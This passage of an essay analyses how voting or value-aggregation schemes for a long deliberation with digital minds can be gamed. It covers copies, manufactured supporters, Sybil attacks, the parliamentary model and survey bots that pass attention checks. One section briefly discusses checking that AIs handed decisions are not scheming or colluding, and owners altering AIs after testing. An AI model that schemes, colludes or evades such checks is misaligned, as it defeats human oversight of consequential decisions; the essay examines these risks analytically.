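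The intuition may not be reliable. A commenter replies that it evolved in a world where nobody could copy people, and that indifference between A and B would look more reasonable if someone else were certain to keep another 50 copies running. Nick Bostrom takes the opposite view to Dai. In a passage that another commenter quotes, he finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be any less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere. He and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal.

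Bostrom seems to have the better case about suffering, but a vote does not measure experience. How many votes 202 identical minds should have depends on what voting is for, as the philosopher Jeff Sebo points out in the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*. People may vote to find the truth by collecting diverse perspectives, or to count preferences. If the purpose is to count preferences, Sebo says, it does not matter that many minds reason in exactly the same way.

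If the purpose of a vote is to find the truth, identical minds add almost nothing. Under Condorcet's theorem, a majority is more reliable than its members only if they judge independently. If 101 identical copies always vote alike and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is also right 60% of the time. A long reflection is largely an attempt to find better answers, so on this argument Vera's copies should start with one shared vote.

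The argument weakens once the copies begin to live separate lives. Dai's copies stay identical because they receive identical inputs, but Vera's will meet different people and read different books. After a thousand years, some of them may have reached their views independently, and they will no longer be one person in many places. Herd's objection is then at its strongest, and the only remaining reason to keep their vote divided is to deter people from copying themselves.

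### Supporters who are not copies

Vera can avoid the divided vote by designing 201 new minds. The rule does not cover them because they have no original whose vote they would share, and if each gets a full vote, her side wins. She could also copy herself and alter the copies until they no longer qualify as copies.

A copy could be defined by its origin or by its resemblance to another mind. Using origin covers the altered copies but requires a trustworthy history of every mind. Resemblance can be judged without that history, but Vera can alter her copies until they are just different enough to count as separate minds. A resemblance test could also deny separate votes to strangers who happen to think alike.

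A broader rule gives each new mind, whether a copy or a new design, a share of its sponsor's vote instead of an additional vote. If Vera sponsors 201 supporters, she and they share her one vote. The total stays at 1,000 votes however many minds people make, so she can win only by acquiring votes that other members already hold.

She may still manage that by recruiting sponsors. If 201 members of the majority each sponsor one of her designs and give it half a vote, waiting falls to 499.5 and going rises to 500.5. Some might do it for money, and others might think they were adopting a companion, unaware that she had designed it to agree with her. Companies are also a problem because they have no vote to share. The charter could give a company's minds no vote until a voting member sponsors them, but their political rights would then depend on a stranger's generosity.

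Making sponsors split their vote with the minds they create is also unfair to those minds. A mind whose maker made no others gets half a vote, while one with 200 siblings gets about a two-hundredth, even if the two are otherwise alike. The gap between human and digital families would be even more unfair if human parents kept their full votes and each of their children received another.

### Waiting periods, tests of divergence and licences

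Human societies already make new people wait to vote, usually for about 18 years, and this is not generally seen as an insult to children. A similar delay for copies would prevent anyone from swinging a vote by making copies the night before. It would do little in a reflection lasting 10,000 years, because 18 years is less than 0.2% of that time.

The rule must also say whether the 18 years are calendar years or years of experience. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience 18 years in less than a week. Counting calendar years would prevent this, but Vera could then switch her copies off for 18 years and wake them, unchanged, on polling day. A sensible rule would require both 18 calendar years and a minimum amount of lived experience.

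Copies may not become independent just because time passes. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition between emulations (detailed software versions of human brains) would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such copies could still vote together after centuries.

Drafters might therefore measure how far the copies have diverged before giving them separate votes. If the test covers personality, Vera can give each copy a different favourite colour, accent and hobby without changing its loyalty. If it covers opinions on the question being voted on, it biases the result, because only copies that disagree with Vera get a vote. Suppose that after some years 60 of her 201 copies favour waiting and only those 60 pass. The count becomes 660 to 400, and the other 141 copies have no vote because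 they still sincerely agree with her.

Licences limit how fast the number of minds can grow. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think societies would then restrict reproduction, either by requiring parents to post a bond that would cover the child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota.

A bond protects public funds better than it protects a vote, because its size depends on the cost of supporting a mind. At $100,000 a mind, 201 supporters would tie up about $20 million, which a rich faction might consider a small price for control of humanity's future. Permits that nobody can sell work better, since Vera could make only one supporter. But the more eager side can still win if its members use more of their permits. If each of the 400 people in the minority makes a mind that agrees with them,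 and only 150 people in the majority do the same, waiting loses 800 to 750.

Over long periods, even small differences in growth decide the outcome. If a 40% minority grows 0.1% a year faster than the 60% majority, it overtakes the majority in a little over 400 years. Herd warns that whichever ideology produces the most voting offspring will control the future, even if it takes a million years. Dearnaley mentions legal limits on the number of new minds, or a requirement that their views be diverse. To enforce diversity, someone would have to classify the views of every new mind, and would have great power over the result. If the regulator kept new minds at the existing ratio of 60 to 40, their votes could not change the outcome unless some of them later changed their views.

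### Designing a supporter and raising a child

Parents also try to pass on their convictions, and no democracy takes away their children's votes because of this. Dearnaley cites the Quiverfull movement in the United States, whose members have many children partly to spread their beliefs. This does not worry him much, because it works only if the children agree with their parents. Herd concedes that parents will have little control over their children's eventual ideology if the children have good access to information.

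The more reliably new minds agree with their maker, the fewer she needs to win a vote. If a child adopts a parent's view 70% of the time and the opposite view 30% of the time, each child improves the parent's side of the count by 0.4 votes on average, so it takes more than 500 children to overcome a majority of 200. A designer whose minds agree with her 99% of the time needs about 205, and may not have to wait 18 years for them to vote. But predictability is a matter of degree, so somebody must decide how predictable a mind's views must be before it counts as manufactured rather than brought up.

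Shulman and Bostrom describe a second difference, in method. Cultures teach children through education, dialogue and admonishment. A proposal to instil particular dispositions by engineering sperm and eggs would be more controversial, partly because it acts before the child exists and so bypasses the child's own mind. A designer can decide in advance whether her creation will ever want to argue with her or resent what she instilled, as a child might with a parent.

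They then give two reasons why the objection may be weaker for digital minds. First, parents can leave a child's preferences to the default course of human reproduction, but a programmer may have no such default and must give the mind some preferences. Second, an engineered human might suffer from a conflict between the implanted desire and the rest of her personality, which a careful designer of digital minds might avoid.

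Both replies concern the treatment of the new mind, and neither helps the 600 people whom Vera outvotes. A programmer may have to choose some preferences for the mind but doesn't have to give it a full vote, and a supporter content with its loyalty changes the count as much as an unhappy one. Shulman and Bostrom themselves consider protecting humans and animals, once machines outnumber them, by creating a supermajority of flourishing digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. This might be a humane way to protect a settlement that people had already reached, but during a deferred deliberation it would be vote-stuffing, even for a good cause.

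Vera could get round a rule that admits only minds that respond to reasons, even though she could not be sure when making them how they would vote. She could make 500 open-minded individuals in private, let them deliberate, and register only the 201 who end up agreeing with her. Each of them would pass any test of open-mindedness. Enforcing a rule against such selection would require tracking every mind from its creation, including those the maker never presented for registration.

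### Copies that did nothing wrong

The main moral objection to all these restrictions is that minds do not choose how they come to exist. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that any arrangement with digital minds might have to respect a principle of ontogeny non-discrimination. Under this principle, two beings that function alike and have the same experiences have equal moral status, however they came to exist. A copy of Vera would then matter as much as Vera, so it is hard to see why the copy would deserve only a two-hundredth of a vote if Vera deserves a whole one.

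Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status does not require equal treatment in every respect. Parents may favour their own children over others of equal status, and practical reasons can sometimes justify unequal laws. In their example of illegal mass replication, the law might limit the political power of the copies, both to remove the incentive for making them and to reduce the consequences.

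The reply is most convincing for Vera's own copies, because each remembers deciding to break the rules. Bostrom and Shulman note that the law holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that closely related digital minds might share responsibilities similarly. The participant in *Superintelligence 18* makes the related point that a copy ruled by another copy is living with a choice she made before the split.

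A copy made from a stolen file doesn't remember making such a decision, and a newly designed mind had no earlier life when it could have made one. The only reasons to limit their votes are to protect other voters and deter future offenders. The law sometimes imposes losses on innocent people for similar reasons. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen painting may have to return it, because otherwise theft would be profitable. But the buyer keeps her other possessions and her vote, while a copy who loses her vote loses her main means of defending everything else.

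Limiting a copy's vote still seems justified, because a vote gives power over other people as well as protection for oneself. If 201 innocent minds receive full votes, 600 other innocent people lose a decision they would have won. But this is no reason to delete the copies, mistreat them or stop them from speaking, and a charter could protect them from all three from the day they exist. The argument for a limit also weakens the longer its effects last. A limit for one ballot is easy to defend, but this ballot may permanently settle the future that the copies will have to live in.

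Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans who had the same power to copy themselves. This test catches restrictions that rest on prejudice against machines. Its weakness is that everyone who answers today is an original. People who had to agree to the rule before learning whether they would be Vera or her two-hundredth copy might insist on stronger protections for copies.

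Dearnaley proposes another solution, at least for very powerful AIs. If their makers had fully aligned them, so that they wanted only what was good for humans, they would decline a vote and explain why offering it was a bad idea. He compares them to the talking cow in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants diners to eat it. Bostrom and Shulman caution that engineered consent is not a reliable safeguard. The solution also relies on the makers' honesty, since a maker could just as easily build minds that accept a vote and use it as he wishes.

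### Handing the decision to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay by a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting Forethought, argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on moral arguments and change their values as a result. The author thinks one promising way to bring this about is to give digital minds economic and political rights, because they could be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions.

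Bentham's Bulldog gives two reasons for handing control to AIs. The first is that AIs could be wiser, faster and more virtuous than humans, who have a long record of serious moral error. The second is that if nearly all future beings are digital, keeping control in human hands would disenfranchise far more minds than handing it over would. The essay cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the figure too literally.

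Only the second argument, that each mind has a right to a say, supports a vote for every digital mind. If wisdom is the reason for the handover, a million copies of one wise AI are no better than one, and counting them separately would let them outvote any dissenting AI with fewer copies. Under the second argument the number of minds does matter, but so does who made them and why.

One reader raised that question in reply to the essay, arguing that states and powerful companies can control AIs in ways nobody can yet control a human, and can rewrite them completely. If digital minds could vote, the reader said, these owners would rapidly multiply minds that all voted in their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by such owners would presumably not be virtuous, and that the essay favours a handover only to virtuous AIs. The reader replied that an owner could build virtuous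 AIs, wait until they had the vote, and then use its access to take control of them.

The reader's second point is more serious. Before any handover, the essay requires strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. The AIs must also have philosophical skill, stable preferences and a record of good decisions when less was at stake. An AI may meet these conditions when tested, but an owner who can alter it afterward can change its vote without adding any new voters.

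The essay proposes its own safeguards against a seizure of power. Governments would tightly restrict the creation of AIs, much as they stop private actors from building nuclear weapons, and an international project might build the most influential AIs. The leading models of several companies would have to agree on a plan before it went ahead, while human and AI investigators checked for collusion. If an early handover went badly, humans could take back control through a legal process.

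If the models must all agree, a company gains nothing by running a million copies of its model, because the model still has only one veto. How much this rule protects against bad plans depends on how independent the models are. If each of three models has a 10% chance of approving a bad plan, all three will approve it one time in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but one time in ten if they learned the same mistake from similar training data. Humans would also need a veto, because otherwise the companies that train the models could still decide the outcome among themselves.

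## Choosing how views are combined

A charter that settles who has a vote must still specify how the votes produce a result. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) argue that choosing a combining rule is a moral decision. Builders who make a machine follow people's combined preferences still face the moral questions, they argue, when they choose the formula. On this view, drafters who leave the rule to technicians are handing them a moral decision. The rule also determines which kind of cheating benefits the cheater. Economists and computer scientists have been proving theorems about this since the 1970s, and most of the results are discouraging.

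### Voters who misreport their views

Suppose 100 people must choose between settling other star systems now, waiting a thousand years, and never going. Forty-five put going now first. Another 35 put waiting first and never going second, and the last 20 put never going first and waiting second. If everyone votes honestly and the option with the most first-place votes wins, humanity goes now. But if the 20 pretend that waiting is their favourite, waiting wins with 55 votes, a result they prefer to going now.

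Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that when at least three options can win, each for some set of ballots, the only voting rule under which no voter can ever get an outcome she prefers by submitting a false ranking is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the winner is always one fixed voter's favourite among the options that can win. The theorem assumes that a finite group of voters may submit any strict ranking of the options, and that the rule picks exactly one winner without using chance.

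Majority voting between two options is an exception to the theorem, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. A rule that uses chance can also be an exception. If officials draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice, a voter has no reason to list anything but her real favourite first. But in the example, this lottery would give the 20 who want never to go a one-in-five chance of deciding for everyone, perhaps permanently.

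Strategic behavior could also distort value extrapolation, even though the machine reads minds instead of counting ballots. People who expect to be read could try to change what they want, and the simulated people might also reason strategically. Arbital addresses one such case in its proposal to let the project's contributors accept or reject the result for all of humanity. If a simulated person worries about this check, the machine deletes the worry and extrapolates the person without it. This works only if the programmers have foreseen the strategic motive and can separate it from the person's sincere views.

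### Voters whom somebody adds

The random ballot gives little protection against Vera, the software mind who copied herself to win a vote. Her 201 copies would raise her side's chance of winning the draw from 40% to just over 50%.

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick (1992), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, studied a dishonest official who knows how everyone will vote. In one version, the official can add up to *k* people from a pool to the list of voters, and must work out whether any choice of people would make his favoured option win. If the option with the most first places wins, a computer can work this out quickly. Under the Condorcet rule, an option wins only if it beats each of the others in a one-to-one vote. They proved that the official's problem is NP-complete under this rule, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable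 time.

Such difficulty would not slow Vera down, although some researchers have treated it as a defence. The official's problem is hard because he must choose among existing people with mixed opinions. Vera doesn't have to search, because she can order minds that all rank her option first and its main rival last. Even for the official, a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in the election he wants to steal.

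### Rules that ignore extra ballots

A more direct defence is a *false-name-proof* rule, under which no voter can get a result she prefers by casting extra ballots under other names. Drafters would normally also want the rule to satisfy *participation*, which means that no voter does better by not voting.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, show how restrictive these two conditions are together, even if the only extra ballots are duplicates of the voter's own. Suppose Vera has voted and a copy of her then casts an identical ballot. If the rule is false-name-proof, the copy's ballot can't improve the result by Vera's ranking. If the rule satisfies participation, the ballot can't make the result worse by the copy's ranking. Since both have the same strict ranking, the result must stay the same. Repeating the argument shows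 that the result depends only on which rankings were submitted, not on how many people submitted each one, so a vote of 999 to 1 must have the same result as a vote of 1 to 999.

Most people would also want the rule to be *neutral* between the options, so that swapping their names on every ballot swaps the result. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, swapping the names produces the same pair of ballots. The result therefore can't change, but neutrality requires it to. No rule that always names a definite winner can satisfy all three conditions.

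Letting a voting rule use chance helps very little. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every neutral rule that may use chance, satisfies participation, and never rewards extra ballots of any kind. Each of these rules ignores the voters with some fixed probability and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

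Even in its most responsive form, where the fixed probability is zero, this rule would be useless for a deliberation. With two options, a coin toss decides a vote of 999 to 1. With three options, a unanimous favourite wins only two times in three, because the rule sometimes draws the other two, and with ten options it wins one time in five.

One solution is to treat the options differently. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a result by Fioravanti and Massó about voters who decide on several items at once, where each voter's view of one item does not depend on what happens to the others. If the rule must be false-name-proof and immune to lying, and every combination of items must be possible, then each item must pass either with a single vote in favour or only with a unanimous vote. A charter could require unanimity to lift the ban on settling other star systems. Vera's 201 supporters could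 not then lift the ban on their own, but one fake opponent could keep it in place forever.

Another defence is to make extra votes expensive. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) studied voters who must pay for each additional vote. For two options, they found a rule whose chance of choosing the majority's favourite approaches certainty as the electorate grows. But when coalitions can share the cost, even the best rule has a relatively low chance of choosing the majority's favourite. A faction that hoped to settle humanity's future would almost certainly pool its money, so a registration fee is weak protection here.

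### Duplicated options

Voting theorists also use the word "clones", but for duplicated options rather than duplicated voters. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987), Nicolaus Tideman applied the word to a set of options that every voter ranks with no other option in between. A rule is *independent of clones* if removing one option from such a set never changes whether the winner comes from the set, or which option wins when the winner comes from outside it.

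Many familiar rules fail this test. Suppose 60 people want to wait and 40 want to go now. Someone who wants to go now proposes splitting "wait" into "wait 1,000 years" and "wait 1,001 years", and the 60 divide equally between the two. Going now then wins with 40 first places, against 30 for each of the others.

Under the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, adding a duplicate can help the option it resembles. With two options, a first place is worth one point, so if 60 people prefer waiting and 40 prefer "go today", waiting wins by 60 to 40. If someone then adds "go tomorrow", which everyone ranks just below "go today", a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Waiting gets 120 points from its 60 supporters, but "go today" gets 80 from its 40 supporters and 60 from its opponents, and wins with 140.

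Instant-runoff voting resists the trick. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices, so once one version of waiting is eliminated, the other has all 60 votes. A charter that lets participants propose options should use a rule that resists this trick. But instant-runoff voting does not stop Vera's copies from winning by 601 to 600, because with two options it is ordinary majority voting.

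### A threshold that allows for false entries

A more promising approach accepts that some false entries will get through and makes the result safe as long as there aren't too many. Let *n* be the number of entries and *s* the largest share of them that could be false. In the worst case for safety, all *sn* false entries support a change. To be sure that more than half of the (1 − *s*)*n* genuine voters also support it, the change needs more than

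*sn* + (1 − *s*)*n*/2 = (1 + *s*)*n*/2

votes. With 1,000 entries and *s* = 10%, that means 551. A lower requirement would not be safe, because 550 votes could come from 100 false entries and exactly half of the 900 genuine voters.

This protection makes genuine change harder. If the 100 false entries all oppose a change, its supporters must find their 551 votes among 900 genuine voters, which is 61% of them. In general the genuine supporters need a share of more than (1 + *s*)/(2(1 − *s*)), which rises quickly:

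| False entries out of 1,000 | Votes a change needs | Share of genuine voters needed if every false entry opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 | 50.1% |
| 50 | 526 | 55.4% |
| 100 | 551 | 61.2% |
| 200 | 601 | 75.1% |
| 300 | 651 | 93.0% |
| 400 | 701 | Impossible, with only 600 genuine voters |

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) reach the same threshold in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*. They express it as a simple majority plus half the share of "sybils", the computer-security term for fake or duplicate identities. They call a rule *safe* if sybils cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and *live* if the genuine voters can change it despite the sybils. With the raised threshold, a rule is both safe and live if sybils make up less than a third of the entries. At a third or more, it is still safe, but the sybils can veto any change.

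The threshold avoids the impossibility results by favouring the status quo and assuming a limit on the number of false entries. Officials do not need to identify the false entries to use it, whereas the divided vote requires them to know whose copy is whose. With Vera's 201 copies among 1,201 entries, a change would need 702 votes, and her side has only 601. But the drafters must estimate *s* in advance, and if she makes 500 copies, she can veto every change even when the threshold is set correctly for that number.

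A supermajority rule can be hard to explain to voters who see a proposal lose with 54% support. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) describe an equivalent rule that adds dummy votes for the status quo. If 100 of 1,000 entries are suspected to be false, officials add 100 dummy votes. A proposal then needs a simple majority of 1,100 votes, which is 551, the same number required under the supermajority rule.

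Dummy votes also help when the question is a number, such as how many years a ban should last. Officials add 100 votes for the present figure and take the median, the middle value when all the votes are put in order. As long as each voter prefers figures closer to their own ideal, 100 false votes can't move the result outside the range between the present figure and the median of the genuine votes, so they can only keep it closer to the present figure.

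Abstention makes the trade-off worse. Suppose 300 of the 900 genuine voters, all opposed to a change, stay at home. To guarantee that a majority of all genuine voters support the change, the rule must still require 451 votes plus a margin of 100 in case the false entries support it, which makes 551 of the 700 votes cast. If the false entries oppose the change instead, it passes only if 551 of the 600 genuine voters who voted support it, or 92%.

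Meir and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a rule can be both safe and live only if 3*s* + 2*m* < 1, where *s* is the share of entries on the roll that are false and *m* is the share that belong to genuine voters who abstain. With 10% false entries, abstainers must make up less than 35% of the roll. If the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine voters, the condition relaxes to 3*s* + *m* < 1, and the limit rises to 70%.

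Real turnout can fall far outside these limits. Meir and colleagues mention a vote on part of the Cambridge, Massachusetts, budget in which 7.5% of eligible voters took part. At that turnout, no rule could guarantee both properties in the worst case, even with no false entries. Random sampling would restore the guarantee only if false entries were below about 3.6% of the roll, and people who care enough to vote are seldom a random sample. A long reflection could lose its ability to change anything because most people had lost interest. A value extrapolation does not depend on turnout, but anyone whose mind left no usable record would have the same effect as an abstainer.

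Favouring the status quo is well justified in a long reflection, because the status quo is a ban on irreversible steps, and a mistaken launch, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be put right later. The justification weakens if existing arrangements are doing serious harm, or if a faction wants the ban to last forever. A faction that wants humanity never to leave the Solar System, for example, can get its way just by preventing anyone else from winning a vote.

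### CEV's coherence rule

CEV also makes change harder than delay, though Yudkowsky gives no formula for it. The machine acts where extrapolated people show *coherence*, which he defines as strong agreement without strong disagreement to offset it. Support counts for less if it is *muddled* (self-contradictory) or has a wide *spread* (the machine can't predict it well). It counts for more if it rests on strong emotion or a settled philosophy. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore fail against a strong, clear preference held by 10%.

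Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and he wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may not be a good reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

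This caution protects against mistakes in the extrapolation, but it also makes a plan easier to block than to force through. Suppose the machine acts only if support for a plan is at least three times as strong as opposition, and that 900 people support a plan and 100 oppose it, all equally strongly. The 100 would need 2,600 extra people to force through a rival plan that the 900 oppose, but only 201 to block the existing plan, since 900 is less than three times 301. They could also block it with no extra people by making their own opposition a little more than three times as strong.

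The attacker can also weaken the other side by corrupting the records of a plan's supporters so that their wishes look confused. This would reduce their weight without changing what any of them appears to want. Yudkowsky would have an immature system call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down when the results became too chaotic. That is a sensible response to an accident, but it rewards sabotage by anyone who benefits when the system does nothing. A ruler who already controls most of the world's resources would benefit, and so would a programmer who hoped to be the one it called.

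A veto can be almost as valuable as a victory, because its holders can demand concessions in exchange for their consent, and they can demand more when everyone else badly wants to proceed. Only vetoes over narrow matters, such as threats to one group's survival, partly avoid this problem, because they leave the majority many other plans to choose from.

Yudkowsky began to doubt the coherence rule soon after writing it. He feared that it would create too much inertia, because people required to compromise on everything would also have to compromise on how to end that requirement. He therefore made the rule optional and suggested that a sufficiently strong win might allow the initial procedure to be rewritten entirely. This makes a veto less valuable but restores the incentive to win, since an attacker who could fake one overwhelming agreement could use it to replace every other protection.

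### The parliamentary model

Another approach is to let people bargain. Nick Bostrom proposed the parliamentary model in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and Newberry and Ord developed it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how much the person believes it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. Arbital suggests using the same model in CEV, with delegates who represent extrapolated people instead of theories.

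The delegates must negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This pretence gives the majority a reason to compromise. Suppose 51% want one future and 49% another, and each side values its own choice at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 8. In an ordinary vote, the 51% get their first choice. If both sides expect a lottery, the majority values the lottery at 5.1 and the minority values it at 4.9, so both prefer the compromise.

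Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) identifies a serious flaw in this arrangement. The lottery amounts to choosing a random participant as dictator, and the delegates bargain with that prospect in mind. In his thought experiment, a few fanatics sincerely want the machine to punish all heretics as severely as possible. Even a small chance of that is so terrible that the heretics' delegates will agree to a lesser punishment to avoid it. The lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily bad, provided the machine could devise something far worse.

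In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and puts numbers on it. Suppose that 1% of people want an outcome 100 times as bad for everyone else as a good outcome would be good. If the other 99% agree on the good outcome and value it at 1, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

to each of them. Since that is worse than getting nothing, they would rather hand over all the resources in the universe than let the bargaining fail. The 1% can extract almost anything. Yudkowsky calls this more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator.

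The worse the outcome a group wants, the fewer members it needs to reduce everyone else's expected value to zero. If the bad outcome is *k* times as bad as the good one is good, this happens once the group's share reaches 1/(1 + *k*). For an outcome a million times as bad, about 8,000 people out of 8 billion would be enough.

This also makes vote-stuffing much easier. To outvote 8 billion people, a faction with no other support would have to manufacture more than 8 billion minds. Under the parliamentary model with *k* = 100, it would need only 80 million, provided that those minds sincerely wanted to do terrible things.

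Extrapolation may well lead most human fanatics to give up their cruel wishes. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants to murder Steve out of hatred but would repudiate the wish if he hated less and became more like the person he wants to be. But a designer could make minds that still endorsed their cruelty after any amount of thought.

A ban on blackmail between delegates wouldn't help either. A blackmailer in the usual sense threatens something he would rather not do, but Cederborg's fanatics would vote for the punishment even if nobody offered them anything to stop. Bostrom wanted such a ban but admitted, in a passage quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, that he had no full specification of it.

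### Bargaining without a random dictator

The simplest fix is to drop the lottery and let delegates bargain knowing that the majority will win. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg points out that this brings back the problem the lottery was meant to solve. If 51% of people agree on everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, the machine must make the 49% suffer. The Condorcet rule has the same result, because the majority's choice beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote. In ordinary politics, a narrow majority that hardly cares will not risk a civil war to persecute its neighbours, but a sufficiently powerful machine could persecute them at no risk to the majority.

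Another proposal keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make nobody worse off. This removes the fanatics' threat, since nobody could vote for mass punishment. Cederborg replies that among billions of people, any action by such a machine, including doing nothing, would make somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no options. A drafter could stipulate that leaving the world as it would have been without the machine is always permissible. But that might then be the only permissible option, since a fanatic could consider any machine that leaves heretics unpunished worse than no machine.

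Bargaining could also start from the world without the machine instead of from the lottery. If everyone else values that world at 0, they lose the hoped-for gain of 1 if talks break down, but they don't risk a loss of 100. The fanatics' power then depends on whether the others can make a deal without them. If a deal needs unanimous consent, one person can hold out for most of the gain, but if it needs only a majority, the majority can again disregard the minority. Requiring a large supermajority reduces both dangers but doesn't eliminate them.

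Instead of bargaining, drafters might have the machine add up how much each person values each option. It would first rescale everyone's scores so that nobody gained influence by using bigger numbers. Cederborg examines a method that gives each person's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. He finds that this method gives enormous power to a person who cares about exactly one option and considers all the others equally worthless.

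If an ordinary person finds half the options good and half bad, rescaling to a variance of 1 puts a gap of 2 between good and bad. For Bob, with *N* options, the gap between his favourite and the rest is about the square root of *N*. With a million options his gap is about 1,000, so he outweighs almost 500 ordinary people. To outweigh 8 billion people who all consider his favourite bad, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. A superintelligent machine would have far more options than that to consider. Cederborg mentions a set of possible successor machines in which each person's delegate may have any number of votes from 0 to 10²⁰. With billions of delegates, the possible combinations vastly exceed the number Bob needs, so one manufactured mind with his preferences could decide the outcome.

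Cederborg suggests restricting which preferences the machine takes into account. It would ignore a preference about another participant unless the preference expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of counting it. The fanatics could no longer threaten the heretics, because by the time the bargaining began, the machine would have discarded their wish to punish them.

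This is the best of the proposed repairs, since it removes the threat instead of changing the odds. But somebody must define when a preference is about Steve. A wish to imprison a murderer is about the murderer and does not express concern for his well-being, so on a plain reading the murderer could have it struck out. Most wishes about shared surroundings affect Steve without mentioning him. A faction could ask for a world in which his religion was impossible to practise and claim to be expressing only a preference about architecture. Steve's approval also offers little protection if someone can threaten him into giving it.

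The restriction also may not protect minds that do not yet exist. A fanatic who could no longer demand that living heretics suffer might ask the machine to create new ones and torture them. Some participants would care about those victims, and Cederborg might count the fanatic's request as a preference about those participants. If nobody cared, the victims would need a content floor against cruelty, because they would have no standing to withhold approval.

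## Checking that participants are real and act freely

A threshold that allows for false entries works only if the drafters can estimate how many there are, and a divided vote requires officials to know which copies belong to whom. Both depend on a way to check that each participant is one eligible person. The process must also stop anyone from dictating what participants say, but the two aims conflict because the more officials record about who took part and how, the easier it is for someone making threats to find out whether a victim obeyed.

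### Invented people and borrowed names

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign for the repeal that generated 8.5 million comments in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments opposing it under invented names.

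Checking names against a population register would have caught the student's comments but not the companies', which used real people's names. Officials need to know that a person exists, that this person is the one taking part, and that the person has not already taken part under another name.

They cannot learn this by studying the answers. In a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood described a program that fills in online surveys as an invented person. It takes a plausible time to read each question, moves the mouse as a human would, and makes and corrects typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.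 The responses would have cost about five cents each, or less than three dollars per poll.

Puzzles no longer keep programs out either. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that passes every challenge in a widely used puzzle system with no more attempts than a person needs. By 2010, people were solving such puzzles for as little as a dollar per thousand, so even a puzzle that no program could solve would not have shown that each account belonged to a different person.

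### The Sybil attack

In what computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many identities to gain influence. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how a computer could tell whether strangers on a network are separate parties. The computer can rely on a trusted agency, test the strangers itself, or accept strangers vouched for by parties it has already tested.

A test of this kind can only measure resources, such as computing power. If each applicant must solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop ten minutes, someone with 10,000 times a laptop's computing power can register 10,000 times in those ten minutes. All applicants must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, one laptop can pass it under a new name every ten minutes.

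Vouching has similar weaknesses. If five members are enough to admit a newcomer, five cheats can vouch for any number of invented people, who can then vouch for more. Even a single cheat can gain many identities if members test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest members, she can show a different identity to each group of five and get 2,000 identities admitted.

Douceur concludes that a large system without a trusted authority could prevent the attack only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone else at the same time, and each participant needed more people to vouch for them than there were cheats. He considers these conditions unrealistic. Even a few cheats can do serious damage. If 25 people in a group of 1,000 each add 20 false entries, a third of the resulting roll of 1,500 is false, which is enough to veto every change under the raised threshold.

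Checks on human bodies avoid part of this problem because each person has only one body. If everyone in the world had to appear in person at the same time, nobody could appear twice. But someone would still have to count the people in each place, and everyone else would have to trust the count.

### Comparing the checks

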